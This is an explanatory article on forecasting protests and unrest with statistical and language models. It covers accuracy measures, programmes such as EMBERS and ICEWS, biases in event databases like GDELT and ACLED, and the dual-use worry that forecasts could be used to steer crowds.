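# Forecasting protests, riots and opinion cascades with AI, and the risk that forecasts are used to steer crowds

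## What is being forecast, and how accuracy is measured

Collective unrest is many people acting together in public against an authority or another group, as in protests, strikes, riots and uprisings against a government. Forecasting it means estimating where and when it will happen. Governments, insurers, aid agencies and researchers use these forecasts. Most come from statistical models that learn from past events and current news, and some now come from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

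Protest is a normal and often lawful part of politics. In *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016) treat it as a way for citizens to tell those in power what they want. They also count 17 Latin American presidents who lost office through resignation or impeachment between 1985 and 2011 under pressure from street demonstrations, most of them violent.

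### Marches, riots, uprisings and cascades

A march that a trade union has announced for Saturday is fairly easy to forecast. The union publishes the time and place because it wants people to come, so the forecaster mostly has to find the notice and read it correctly. Many protests are announced in advance because people give something up to march, a large march is more likely to succeed than a small one, and a large crowd needs notice. Muthiah and colleagues looked into the background of 288 protests and found advance announcements for 225. Another 49 looked spontaneous, and they could not tell for the remaining 14.

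A spontaneous riot comes with no notice. In 2016 Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, in *EMBERS at 4 years*, reviewed EMBERS, an automated system that had been sending out protest alerts for Latin American cities since 2012. They sort unrest by two unknowns, its cause and its timing. With a spontaneous outbreak the cause is often plain enough, because people have been angry about prices or the police for years. The timing depends on a trigger. In Brazil in June 2013 the trigger was a rise in public transport fares from R$3 to R$3.20, and millions of people eventually joined the demonstrations. The forecaster has to tell that fare rise apart from all the ones that people grumble about and pay. (Violence is a separate matter from spontaneity: a march with a permit can turn into a riot, and a forecast of the march does not settle whether it will.)

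Mass uprisings are rarer, and they spread across a country and may threaten the government itself. They can start with a small event. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, recall that Syria's 2011 protests, and then its civil war, followed the torture of some teenage boys who had painted graffiti on school walls. It matters a great deal whether a forecast concerns onset, the start of unrest where there was none, or continuation, because once crowds fill the streets, one day's protests are a good guide to the next day's. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports that its models forecast the next day's protest activity well during that uprising, and concludes that the revolution followed predictable patterns. But the models were applied in retrospect to an uprising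 already under way, so their success does not show that anyone could have predicted the day it began.

In an online opinion cascade, each person's post prompts others to follow. A cascade has no physical location and may end without anyone leaving the house. Newspaper reports usually settle whether a protest took place, but for a cascade the forecaster must decide what counts as the event, such as a hashtag passing 100,000 posts. People who forecast street protest have mostly used cascades as a clue, and EMBERS has a component that looks for them in organising activity on Twitter. This clue needs careful handling, because *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) cites a study of Egyptian tweets during the Arab Spring in which only posts that explicitly looked ahead to a coming protest helped to predict one, while the general volume of political talk did not.

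### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each forecast covers a place and a period of time, which together are its forecast unit. In EMBERS the unit is a city-day, such as Caracas on 18 February. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti forecast roadblocks for each day up to a week ahead. Their forecasts cover Bolivia as a whole because more than 90 percent of the headlines they used did not name the road.

The base rate is the share of units, such as days or country-years, in which the event happens, so it depends on the unit chosen. Social conflict blocked at least one of six major Bolivian routes on roughly 38 to 41 percent of days. By contrast, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues found in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* that major instability began in only 1.9 percent of country-years (141 episodes in about 7,500). If a city has one protest every month, the base rate is about 3 percent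 for days and 100 percent for months, so forecasting a protest there next month is safe but fairly useless.

Suppose a forecaster covers ten cities for ten days and, for each of the 100 city-days, either raises an alarm or does not. The counts below are invented.

| | Protest | No protest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| No alarm | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The forecaster was right on 90 of the 100 city-days, so accuracy in the everyday sense is 90 percent. A forecaster who never raised an alarm would also have been right 90 times. Precision and recall distinguish the two. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out right, here 6 of 12, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of real events that the forecaster caught, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent, compared with zero for the forecaster who never raised an alarm.

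Improving recall usually lowers precision. A forecaster who issues alerts on weaker evidence predicts more of the protests that happen but also raises more false alarms. Which measure matters more depends on the user. According to Muthiah and colleagues, some of the analysts who received EMBERS alerts wanted high recall and sifted the alerts themselves, while others wanted fewer alerts that they could trust.

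Most models produce a probability, and someone then picks a cut-off above which it becomes an alarm. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks cases, without using a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen event case a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a protest day and a quiet day. If we know only whether there was an alarm, 504 pairs are in the right order, 24 are in the wrong order and 372 are ties, which count half. That gives an AUC of 690/900, or about 0.77. AUC can't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low, because halving them all keeps their order and so leaves it unchanged.

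The Brier score does look at the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the forecaster in the table stated 50 percent on each alarm day and 5 percent on every other day, the score would be about 0.068. Someone who knew only the base rate and stated 10 percent every day would score 0.09, so the forecaster's error is about a quarter lower. A Brier score means little without this benchmark, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a base rate *p*.

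The Bolivian system shows why. At one day ahead, its best version had an AUC of 0.677, meaning it ranked a roadblock day above a clear day about two times in three. Its Brier score was 0.220. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti present this as a 10.9 percent improvement on a model that used only seasonal patterns, which scored 0.247. But with a base rate of 38 to 41 percent, forecasting that same probability every day would score about 0.24. If the base rate held over the test period, the seasonal model did slightly worse than this constant forecast, and the full system's gain over the constant was real but modest, at roughly 7 to 9 percent.

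Lead time is how long before an event, or before the first news report of it, a forecaster issued the warning. EMBERS used the news report, so an alert sent after a protest had begun but before any newspaper covered it could still earn credit. EMBERS also counted inexact matches, so a protest it "predicted" could differ from the alert in date, place and cause. In one worked example, EMBERS sent an alert on 3 March 2013 for a protest in Curitiba, Brazil, on 10 March, by people in education, about jobs and wages. The matching protest was about housing and took place on 8 March in Matinhos, about 85 kilometres away. The press reported it on 9 March, so the alert received a lead time of six days. Its quality score was 3.09 out of 4.

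### Thirty years of forecasting programmes

Murphy and colleagues trace quantitative conflict research back to the 1960s, when the Correlates of War project began to collect data on past wars. Sustained forecasting for the US government started in 1994 with a CIA-funded panel of academics. A timeline by Parus Analytics lists the panel as the State Failures Project until 2001 and as the Political Instability Task Force from 2002. The model that Goldstone and colleagues published for the task force in 2010 used only four variables to forecast instability two years ahead. Instability meant civil wars, genocides, collapses of state authority and reversals of democracy. It did not include peaceful movements that replaced a dictatorship with a democracy. The paper's main accuracy figure, over 80 percent, comes from samples with three stable country-years for every onset of instability, while the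 real ratio was about fifty to one.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS, in 2007, which narrowed the forecast window from years to months. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes monthly forecasts, up to three months ahead, of rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis in 29 countries, all in the area of the US Pacific Command. The models used event counts that software produced from a stream of news stories. According to the blog Predictive Heuristics, *Wired* criticised ICEWS in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, although the system covered only Asia at the time. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, advertised an "aggregate forecast accuracy of more than 80 percent". For rare crises, the forecast in the table that never predicts a crisis could match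 that accuracy.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, then sought forecasts for individual cities and days. Its programme ran from April 2012 to April 2015, and IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)* states the aim, to "beat the news" by combining many kinds of public data. Three contractors took part, and the team at Virginia Tech built EMBERS. The programme's best feature was its scoring, because teams had to deliver warnings before the news broke and an outside organisation, MITRE, checked the EMBERS alerts against a catalogue of protests that its analysts compiled from newspapers. IARPA reported an average lead time of eight days for civil unrest. In 2015 it sought bids for a successor, *Mercury*, meant to make similar forecasts from intercepted foreign communications in Arabic-speaking countries of the Middle East and North Africa.

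Language models are now used in this field both to read text and to forecast events directly. In the Bolivian system, small language models turn each headline into numbers, and a conventional classifier combines these with the seasonal pattern. For a direct forecast, a user asks a large model how likely an event is and gets a probability back. By 2024, Murphy and colleagues could cite groups of language models that had outperformed groups of people in forecasting tournaments, though tournament scores are weak evidence of how well models forecast riots.

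### Knowing, preparing and changing

The wish to act on unrest as well as predict it is older than all of these programmes. In December 1964 the Special Operations Research Office, an Army-funded institute at American University in Washington, sent scholars a description of a study called Project Camelot (reprinted in *Project Camelot and Chile*). The study was meant to determine whether a general model of society could "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries.

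According to the historian Joy Rohde's *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (2007), the US Army's researchers planned to spend four to six million dollars over three to four years on Project Camelot. They would study 21 past internal wars, then five countries that looked close to revolution, and finally test their model on a single country. They hoped to produce an early warning system for revolutions and a set of tested procedures for preventing them. In the spring of 1965, the anthropologist Hugo Nutini, who was sounding out Chilean scholars for the project, told them that the National Science Foundation was funding it. The sociologist Johan Galtung, a visiting professor in Chile, had a document that named the Army, and he showed it to others. Chilean legislators announced an inquiry, and the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled Camelot on 8 July 1965, before the research had begun.

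Camelot produced no model, so it is not evidence that prediction gives anyone power over crowds. It does show that people feared such power long before the technology existed. Chilean newspapers of the left and the right called the project a "Pentagon plot", while Robert Boguslaw, one of the researchers, saw it as a search for "nonmilitary and nonviolent solutions to international problems".

The phrase "predict and influence" lumps together aims that users of forecasts may have separately. A political scientist or a diplomat may only want an honest probability, with no plan to act on it. Other users want to prepare. If roadblocks are likely on Thursday, a haulage firm can send its trucks on Wednesday and a hospital can order oxygen early. These users take the protest as given. They need a date, a place and enough lead time, but they hardly need to know why people are angry.

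The third is to change the event by making the crowd larger, smaller, calmer or more violent than it would have been. This is steering. It requires knowing what would happen if someone acted and what would happen if they did not, and a probability of protest alone gives neither.

Using a forecast to change an event can be benign. Muthiah and colleagues, in their review of EMBERS, argue that a government which sees a grievance coming can deal with it in time, and the organisers may then call off the march. They accept that governments, including democratic ones, could also abuse such a system. An alert that lets a ministry settle a pay dispute would also let the police arrest the organisers. Preparing for a protest can also steer it, since riot police sent to watch a crowd may change its mood.

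People who build and fund these systems have often wanted to influence events as well as predict them. Ward and colleagues open their account of ICEWS by asking whether forecasts could have let governments "prepare for or even influence" events such as the Arab Spring. In a pitch to IARPA for the University of Illinois's Cline Center, Nardulli offered to forecast both the emergence of sustained unrest and "the impact of interventions" on its course. Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) describes the belief behind such hopes, that if we know what will occur, we can intervene in its causes. The people in the crowd are rarely the intended users. Grill (2021), in *Future Protest Made Risky*, examined research and products for predicting unrest and found that they present protest as a risk for armies, police forces and industries to avert, and almost entirely omit protesters' perspectives.

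Engineers and ethicists call a capability dual use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. People usually picture a bad actor misusing a good tool. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on disaster-response technology, adds a slower process in which data, methods and categories move from one setting to another. A system for mapping floods is later used to watch a border, and a label meant for rescuers becomes a sign of a security threat. Protest alerts could be repurposed in the same way. Each alert described in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) gives the time and city of a likely protest, which part of the population will take part and why, and the probability that it will happen. A haulage firm needs only the time and city, but the alert also includes the rest. The dual-use question about unrest forecasting is therefore how much power to change a crowd comes with the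 ability to know and prepare, and who gets that power.

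## The event records that models learn from, and their errors

Forecasting models learn from records of past protests. Because no one counts protests directly across whole continents, forecasters use event data, which are databases of dated, located records of protests and violence compiled from news reports. They later check their forecasts against the same databases, so an error in the records can distort both what a model learns and how its accuracy is scored.

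### From the street to the database

If 200 teachers in a provincial town march to the regional education office over unpaid wages, their march may become one row in a database, giving the date, the place, who acted, what they did and against whom.

Event databases are mostly built from written news articles, so they can miss protests that journalists don't write about. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023) interviewed journalists for *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*. One said that a protest usually needs thousands of people to get a written story, while photographers and video crews may cover a crowd of fifteen. The researchers also followed the Associated Press's coverage plans for a month in 2023. The agency planned photos or video but no text for 25 of 65 protests and similar events. Databases that rely on text would miss those 25 unless another outlet wrote about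 them.

If a local newspaper reports the teachers' march, a human or software coder then has to identify the actors and the action. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) explain how older programs did this in *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, published in *Science*. The programs split a single sentence into subject, verb and object, then looked up the verb in a coding scheme such as CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). "Teachers marched on the education office" would be coded with teachers as the actor, protest as the action and the education ministry as the target.

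Verbs are harder to code than this suggests. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike. Under a newer scheme called PLOVER, announcing the strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. The teachers' union may well announce its march on Monday, and a program that only matches the word "march" will record a protest a day early. If the union calls the march off, the program will have recorded a protest that never happened.

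The article may also mention the education office without naming the town. Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LEMONADE*, encountered this problem when they built a test for software from the records of ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a non-profit whose experts use maps and field reports as well as news articles. Many of the recorded locations were not in the articles, so the researchers had to relabel them before they could test software on the text alone. GDELT Cloud, a commercial service that codes news automatically, warns that it places most events only at the central point of a country or region. That is precise enough for a national monthly count, but it would put the teachers in the wrong town.

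Finally, the march may be counted more than once, because five outlets may cover it and one of them may mention it again on the anniversary. In *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a study of violence in Colombia, people checked a sample of articles by hand and found that 734 of them, or 24.2 percent, covered only 189 events. Counting each article as a separate event would have overstated the number of events in the sample by about a fifth. To find duplicates in the remaining articles, the researchers trained a model to estimate the probability that two reports dated within a month of each other described the same event. They then grouped the articles that matched one another.

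### Who does the coding

People can build these records by hand, software can build them automatically, or software can find the articles and leave the judgement to people. Software covers far more events for the money but makes more mistakes. *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest* (Olsen, Simon and colleagues, 2024) reports that political scientists usually choose a hand-coded database if one covers their question. One partly automated database of protests in autocracies uses a trained filter to pick out relevant articles, which halves the coders' workload but discards 10 percent of the relevant ones.

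| Record | Who codes it | Coverage | Size or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Standard Report | MITRE's analysts, by hand | Latin America, from 2011 | Used to score IARPA's programme, which ended in 2015 |
| SPEED (University of Illinois) | Software finds articles and names; people build the record | Worldwide | About 62,000 events by 2024 |
| ACLED | About 200 regional experts | Worldwide | About 2 million events by 2024; updated weekly |
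| GDELT | Software | Worldwide | Roughly ten times the size of ICEWS; still running |
| ICEWS | Software | Worldwide | Ended in April 2023 |
| POLECAT | Newer machine-learning software | Worldwide, from 2018 | About 2.2 million rows to July 2024; no longer updated |

ACLED is the main event record that still relies on people to compile it. According to Tom Hart's *Assessing Challenges* (2025), it draws on more than 3,000 sources in about 80 languages. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is the main automated record. Researchers still use it for recent unrest. *Investigating Forecasting Capabilities of Narrative Networks on Emerging Stories* (2026) used it for the Iranian protests of 2025–26, after removing near-identical copies of wire stories.

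The event data from ICEWS, the Pentagon's crisis warning system, have had a less settled history. POLECAT replaced them in April 2023, and Parus Analytics describes the change in method: the new coder learned from 250 to 500 examples of each category instead of a dictionary, and it took in passages instead of single sentences. It also cut more than 250 CAMEO codes to 18 event types. But when *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) removed rows that named no actor, or one actor and no recipient, only a quarter of POLECAT was left. (Some of the discarded rows may have been perfectly good records of marches aimed at nobody in particular.)

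POLECAT stopped receiving updates in 2024. Dell'Orto and Kommandeur (2026), in *GENOME*, offer a replacement that uses language models to code newswire stories and dates each event by when it happened instead of when the press reported it. Over a five-month overlap, the replacement agreed closely with POLECAT on conflict. A forecaster who built a model on ICEWS would have to join three databases with different coding rules to extend the data to the present, and could mistake a jump where two of them meet for a change in unrest.

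### How badly the records disagreed in 2016

Wang and colleagues tested whether databases meant to record the same protests did so. They compared daily counts of Latin American protests in GDELT and ICEWS, two automated databases, with those in the Gold Standard Report, which is coded by hand. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The average correlation with the hand-coded counts was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, so each accounted for about 5 percent of the day-to-day variation in those counts. GDELT and ICEWS also agreed poorly with each other, with a correlation of 0.317. Another database, SPEED, recorded a protest on the same day as GDELT 17.2 percent of the time and on the same day as ICEWS 10.3 percent of the time.

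Daily counts are a strict test, because a protest that one database dates to Tuesday and another to Wednesday counts as a disagreement. The databases agreed more closely on weekly or monthly counts, during big surges such as Venezuela's in early 2014, and in countries that the Western press covers often, such as Brazil.

Researchers checked whether GDELT's protests were real by retrieving the source articles for 344,481 protest records from 2013 and 2014 that had working links. They filtered the articles by keyword and date, removed duplicates and used a trained classifier to separate actual protests from planned ones and from unrelated articles. Only 21 percent of the valid links pointed to a true protest. ICEWS was more accurate, with about 80 percent of its keyword-filtered events classified as protests, though it also contained duplicates.

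Two of the four authors worked at Virginia Tech, which built EMBERS, and the Gold Standard Report was the record that EMBERS had to match. This is some reason to be cautious about treating the report as the truth, especially as its compilers also worked from the press. However, the 21 percent figure does not depend on the report, and a hand check of 1,000 records roughly agreed with the classifier's results. These numbers describe GDELT and ICEWS in the mid-2010s, so they shouldn't be used as error rates for the automated records of 2026. They are relevant to the many forecasting models that researchers trained on those databases at the time.

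### What language models have changed

Language models have helped most with duplicates. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on the workflow of the Global Terrorism Database, where experts first sort articles into sets that describe the same event. The researchers measured the sorting with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The existing method, based on shared words, scored 0.10. A small language model that first cut news digests into single stories scored 0.63 and exactly reproduced 203 of the experts' 371 sets. Experts worked 25 percent faster when they could see a model's suggestions for details such as the weapon and the number killed. But when the articles didn't give a detail, most models left the field blank only about a quarter of the time and otherwise invented a value.

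Language models are also better than the older dictionary programs at choosing an event's category. He and colleagues gave four small open models a sentence and asked them to choose one of 15 event types. The models averaged an F1 of 0.457 with category names alone and 0.633 with a full codebook of definitions, examples and rules. The second score was well above that of an older dictionary program, but a purpose-built system with hand-written rules scored 0.824. More worrying, 21.2 percent of the models' answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the codebook's entries and left the definitions unchanged. Rearranging a prompt could therefore turn protests into threats in the data a forecaster uses.

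Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had language models sort 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon into ACLED's six categories. The models labelled protests almost perfectly but had more trouble with battles between armed groups. In Cameroon, Google's Gemma 3 4B labelled 62 of 339 battles as violence against civilians and never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise violence against civilians when the state had committed it. A forecaster who used such labels would underestimate the danger from soldiers and police.

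The labels also depended on wording. Adding "using excessive force" to descriptions of Nigerian events changed 19.3 percent of the labels, compared with 4.4 percent for neutral edits. Adding "violating human rights" to descriptions of events in Cameroon changed 66.7 percent, but that figure rests on six cases. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED changed their labels far less often. They were also 94 to 97 percent accurate, compared with 62 to 79 percent for models without this extra training.

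All of these models were small, and Muki and Owolabi chose theirs partly because they are cheap to run, so larger models may well do better. But their test was easier than the real job. It used ACLED's own short descriptions, so an expert had already found each event, merged the reports and written a clear summary. Semnani and colleagues set the harder task of extracting every detail from raw articles in 20 languages. Their best system without task-specific training scored an F1 of 58.3 percent, about 20 points below systems trained on ACLED's examples.

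ACLED's researchers still code its events, using automated tagging and article collection to save time. The models that code events best learned from records that people made by hand, so replacing those people would end the supply of new examples.

### The events that nobody wrote about

Better coding can't recover an event that never reached the coder. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, measured how unevenly the press covers conflict, as a first step towards testing language models' forecasts. For each of 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026, Nemkova divided the average monthly number of English-language articles in GDELT by the average monthly number of events in ACLED:

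Attention ratio = articles in GDELT ÷ events in ACLED

Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap. Israel is an extreme case, but even Ukraine, with 4.21 articles per event, had about 15 times Myanmar's figure.

The measure covers armed violence as well as protests. It leaves out reporting in Burmese and other local languages, and a local reader would know of much that GDELT lacks. The ratio also depends on how thoroughly ACLED searches for events. ACLED reports that in November 2024 it added more than 15,000 events in Myanmar from a single outlet, Khit Thit Media, each of which lowers Myanmar's ratio. Nemkova argues that the true gap is probably even wider, because ACLED misses more events where journalists have less access.

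Governments can widen gaps in event records by shutting down the internet during protests. Other gaps arise from what editors consider news. Shaver and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which they used news-based data to try to reproduce published findings that were based on high-quality official records. They could not reproduce most of them.

### What the forecaster learns instead

Suppose that two towns each have ten protests a month. Reporters live in one of them, and 80 percent of its protests reach the database, but only 20 percent of the other town's do. The database shows eight protests and two. In general,

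recorded protests ≈ actual protests × share recorded

and a model trained on the left-hand side can't separate the two terms on the right. It will rate the first town as four times as restless. If an election then brings reporters to the second town and the share recorded doubles, the model will see unrest double on quiet streets. What it has learned to predict is partly news coverage. If its inputs are news articles too, it may do this very well.

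ACLED's list of known gaps shows how large these shifts can be. In June 2025, ACLED lost a partner that had contributed about 65 percent of its events in Benin. A new local network in Somalia raised weekly events by about half. One Dutch news source added almost 1,000 demonstrations and related events to the Netherlands' record from 2020 on. When a new partner increased the count in one Brazilian state, ACLED's *Data update* (2026) attributed the rise to a change of method. A model that downloads the numbers every week won't account for that change unless someone builds in a correction.

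Filling gaps in the records later can also distort tests of a model. In March 2025, cuts to American aid led ACLED to lose a partner that supplied about 20 percent of its Nigerian events, and ACLED did not publish replacement data for the following months until March 2026. Anyone who now tests a model on Nigeria in 2025 gives it a fuller record than forecasters had at the time, so the test will probably overstate the model's accuracy.

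A forecaster's score also depends on the record used to check it. If it issues ten alarms and a real protest follows each one, its precision is 80 percent against a hand-coded database that contains eight of those protests, but 40 percent against an automated one that contains four. A flawed database can also inflate the score of a model trained and tested on it, because forecasts that match its entries count as correct even when the entries correspond to no real protest. MITRE's separate, hand-coded record was a much better test for EMBERS, but an alert would still count as a false alarm if no newspaper covered the protest or if the authorities prevented it.

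## Daily alerts for cities: how short-range protest forecasting works

EMBERS, which covered ten Latin American countries, is the best-documented attempt to forecast protests in particular cities on particular days. Its main strength as evidence is that it ran live. From November 2012, it emailed each alert to IARPA and MITRE as soon as it produced one, without human review. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* reports that the system sent about 40 warnings a day and more than 12,000 by 2014.

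### Turning text into dates and places

EMBERS began by collecting news stories, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages and figures such as exchange rates. A call to protest may say only "tomorrow, in the square", because its readers know what day it is and where they are. In the next stage, called enrichment, software identified the language, picked out the names of people and places, and converted relative dates into calendar dates, so "tomorrow" in a union's post could become 15 January 2013. In their paper on planned protests, Muthiah and colleagues report that the software got just over 80 percent of dates right.

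Identifying a protest's location was harder. Only about 5 percent of tweets carried coordinates, and their senders tended to be richer than average. News articles often mention several places. One Venezuelan article about a student march in Caracas also named El Rosal and Chacao and quoted the mayor of Baruta. There is another El Rosal in Colombia. The software gave full weight to place names and half weight to names inside titles such as "mayor of Baruta". If a name was ambiguous, it favoured the place with more people. For this article it chose Caracas, with a confidence of only 0.42.

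### Five prediction models

EMBERS then ran five models side by side. The planned protest model searched for announcements by finding phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It used a list of 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. Facebook event pages were easier to use because most already gave the date and place.

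A fixed list of phrases can miss a new grievance, so a second model, dynamic query expansion, built its own list. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets that contained them, and picked out other words distinctive of those tweets. It added these to the search and repeated until the list settled, usually after three to five rounds. In Venezuela in 2014, the model added "toilet paper" because a shortage of it had led to protests.

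The volume-based model counted how often 614 words and 192 phrases connected with unrest appeared each day. It combined these counts with the exchange rate, the use of Tor (a network that hides its users' identity and location), and event counts from ICEWS and GDELT, which contain errors. A regression estimated the probability of unrest in the country. *Multi-Source Models for Civil Unrest Forecasting* uses similar inputs to make daily forecasts for six Latin American countries from November 2012 to August 2014.

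The cascade regression model followed chains of tweets. If someone tweeted about a topic and one of their followers tweeted about it soon afterwards, the model treated the follower's tweet as a response and then checked the follower's own followers. It used the size and duration of these chains to estimate the chance of a protest on the same topic the next day. The method can mistake a shared reaction for influence, since both people may have watched the same news.

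The baseline model used only MITRE's record of protests from the past three months. It looked for combinations of place, reason, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice, and forecast two weeks ahead that they would occur again. When the EMBERS team compared all five models for one month, the baseline's alerts had an average quality of 3.0 out of 4. The cascade model also scored 3.0, though it issued alerts for only two countries, and the other three scored between 2.76 and 2.97. Many Latin American protests are evidently routine enough to be forecast fairly well from a good record of recent ones. But each model found only some of the protests, so EMBERS needed all five for good recall.

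### Merging and suppressing alerts

Models that share sources produce duplicate alerts, so a component called the fusion and suppression engine discarded any alert that repeated the place, date, group and reason of an earlier one. If only the date differed, by two days or less, the engine treated the new alert as an update.

The engine also edited alerts. When a model could not supply a detail, such as the group involved, the engine filled it in based on what had been common in MITRE's record. When a model placed a protest in a city where that kind of protest was unlikely, the engine could move the alert to a nearby city with more of a history of them. This is sensible for routine protests but less so for a town's first big protest, because the engine would tend to move that alert elsewhere.

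Finally, the engine estimated the quality of each alert and withheld the weak ones. This raised the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2 but lowered recall somewhat. EMBERS's published quality scores therefore depend partly on which alerts it withheld.

### How an alert earned its score

The Curitiba alert described earlier, which was two days and 85 kilometres off, shows how the scoring worked. Each of the alert's four parts could earn up to one point.

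| Part | Alert | Actual protest | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Who | People in education | People in education | 1.00 |
| Why | Jobs and wages, non-violent | Housing, non-violent | 0.66 |
| When | 10 March | 8 March | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Where | Curitiba | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Total | | | 3.09 |

The "why" score gives a third of a point each for forecasting unrest at all, giving the right reason and correctly forecasting whether it would be violent. Every matched alert gets the first third automatically. This alert had the wrong reason, so it lost a third of a point. The date score falls to zero when the forecast is seven days off, and the location score when it is 300 kilometres off.

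To score EMBERS's alerts, its evaluators first had to decide which protest each one predicted. They chose the pairings that gave the highest total quality. They could pair an alert with a protest only if the alert named the right country, the predicted and actual dates were within seven days of each other, and the alert came before the news report of the protest. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

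Suppose EMBERS forecasts a teachers' march in Bogotá on Monday and a truckers' march there on Friday, but the truckers march on Monday and the teachers on Friday. The evaluators would match each alert to the same group's march, so each alert would be four days off but otherwise perfect, and would score 3.43. If they had to match alerts to protests in date order, Monday's alert would be matched to the truckers' march. It would have the wrong group and reason, and would score 2.66.

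Under the loosest rules, a precision of 87 percent means that 87 percent of alerts could be paired with some protest in the same country within a week, even if they named the wrong city or day. That standard is fairly easy to meet in countries with a great many protests, such as Brazil or Mexico.

The EMBERS team also tried stricter rules. When they matched alerts to protests in order, they found fewer matches and lower quality, but EMBERS still beat a simple model based on past rates. The planned protest model's quality fell only gradually as they narrowed the permitted gap in dates from seven days to one. Generous matching therefore inflates EMBERS's scores more than its advantage over simpler methods.

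Counting lead time to the news report also overstates how much warning EMBERS gives. On 27 December 2013, EMBERS issued an alert for a protest in Quito on 4 January. The protest took place on 2 January, and the press reported it on 5 January. The official lead time was nine days, but a hospital or a haulage firm would have had six days' notice. The baseline model raises the average lead time further by issuing alerts two weeks ahead without any sign that a protest is coming.

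### Targets, results and a simple rival

IARPA set targets for the end of each year of its programme. In their review of EMBERS, Muthiah and colleagues give the results:

| Measure | Month 12: target / result | Month 24: target / result | Month 36: target / result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
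| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

EMBERS easily beat the lead-time target. It missed the quality target every time, but by less each year. By month 36 it was forecasting 79 percent of the protests in MITRE's record, and 87 percent of its alerts matched a recorded protest. This is a good result for a live system with no human help, even though the matching was generous.

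The probability score is less impressive than it looks. It is 1 minus the Brier score, calculated only for the alerts that EMBERS sent. With a precision of 0.87, giving every alert a probability of 87 percent would have scored about 0.89, slightly more than EMBERS did. A constant forecast would also have scored higher at months 12 and 24. Nobody would have known the right constant in advance. A user could reasonably trust EMBERS's alerts as a group, but these figures give little reason to rely on the exact probability attached to each one.

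The most useful comparison is with a base-rate model, which generated alerts from the rate of protests over the previous three months. The evaluators matched and scored its alerts in the same lenient way. From September to December 2013, with location scored by country, state and city, the base-rate model averaged about 2.5 out of 4 and EMBERS averaged between 3.1 and 3.3. Scoring location by distance raised both averages and narrowed the gap to about half a point. In 2013 EMBERS also made almost twice as many perfect forecasts, with the right group, reason, city and day.

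Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS on surges. They picked 13 cases, each a country in a particular month, in which some kind of protest was far more common than the previous three months would suggest. EMBERS forecast a larger share of the protests in these surges than the base-rate model did. But the base-rate model extrapolates from the past three months, so it is bound to do badly in a surge. Comparing EMBERS with a forecast that this week's protests will repeat last week's would have been a harder test. In one of the 13 cases, Brazil in June 2013, EMBERS did well over the month as a whole but missed the beginning.

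### Where the alerts came from

About 68 percent of EMBERS's alerts during the Brazilian protests of June 2013 came from its planned protest model, which found announcements of upcoming protests. Finding these announcements was still useful. On 26 June, for example, the system issued an alert for Fortaleza, where about 5,000 protesters clashed with police the next day near a stadium hosting an international football match.

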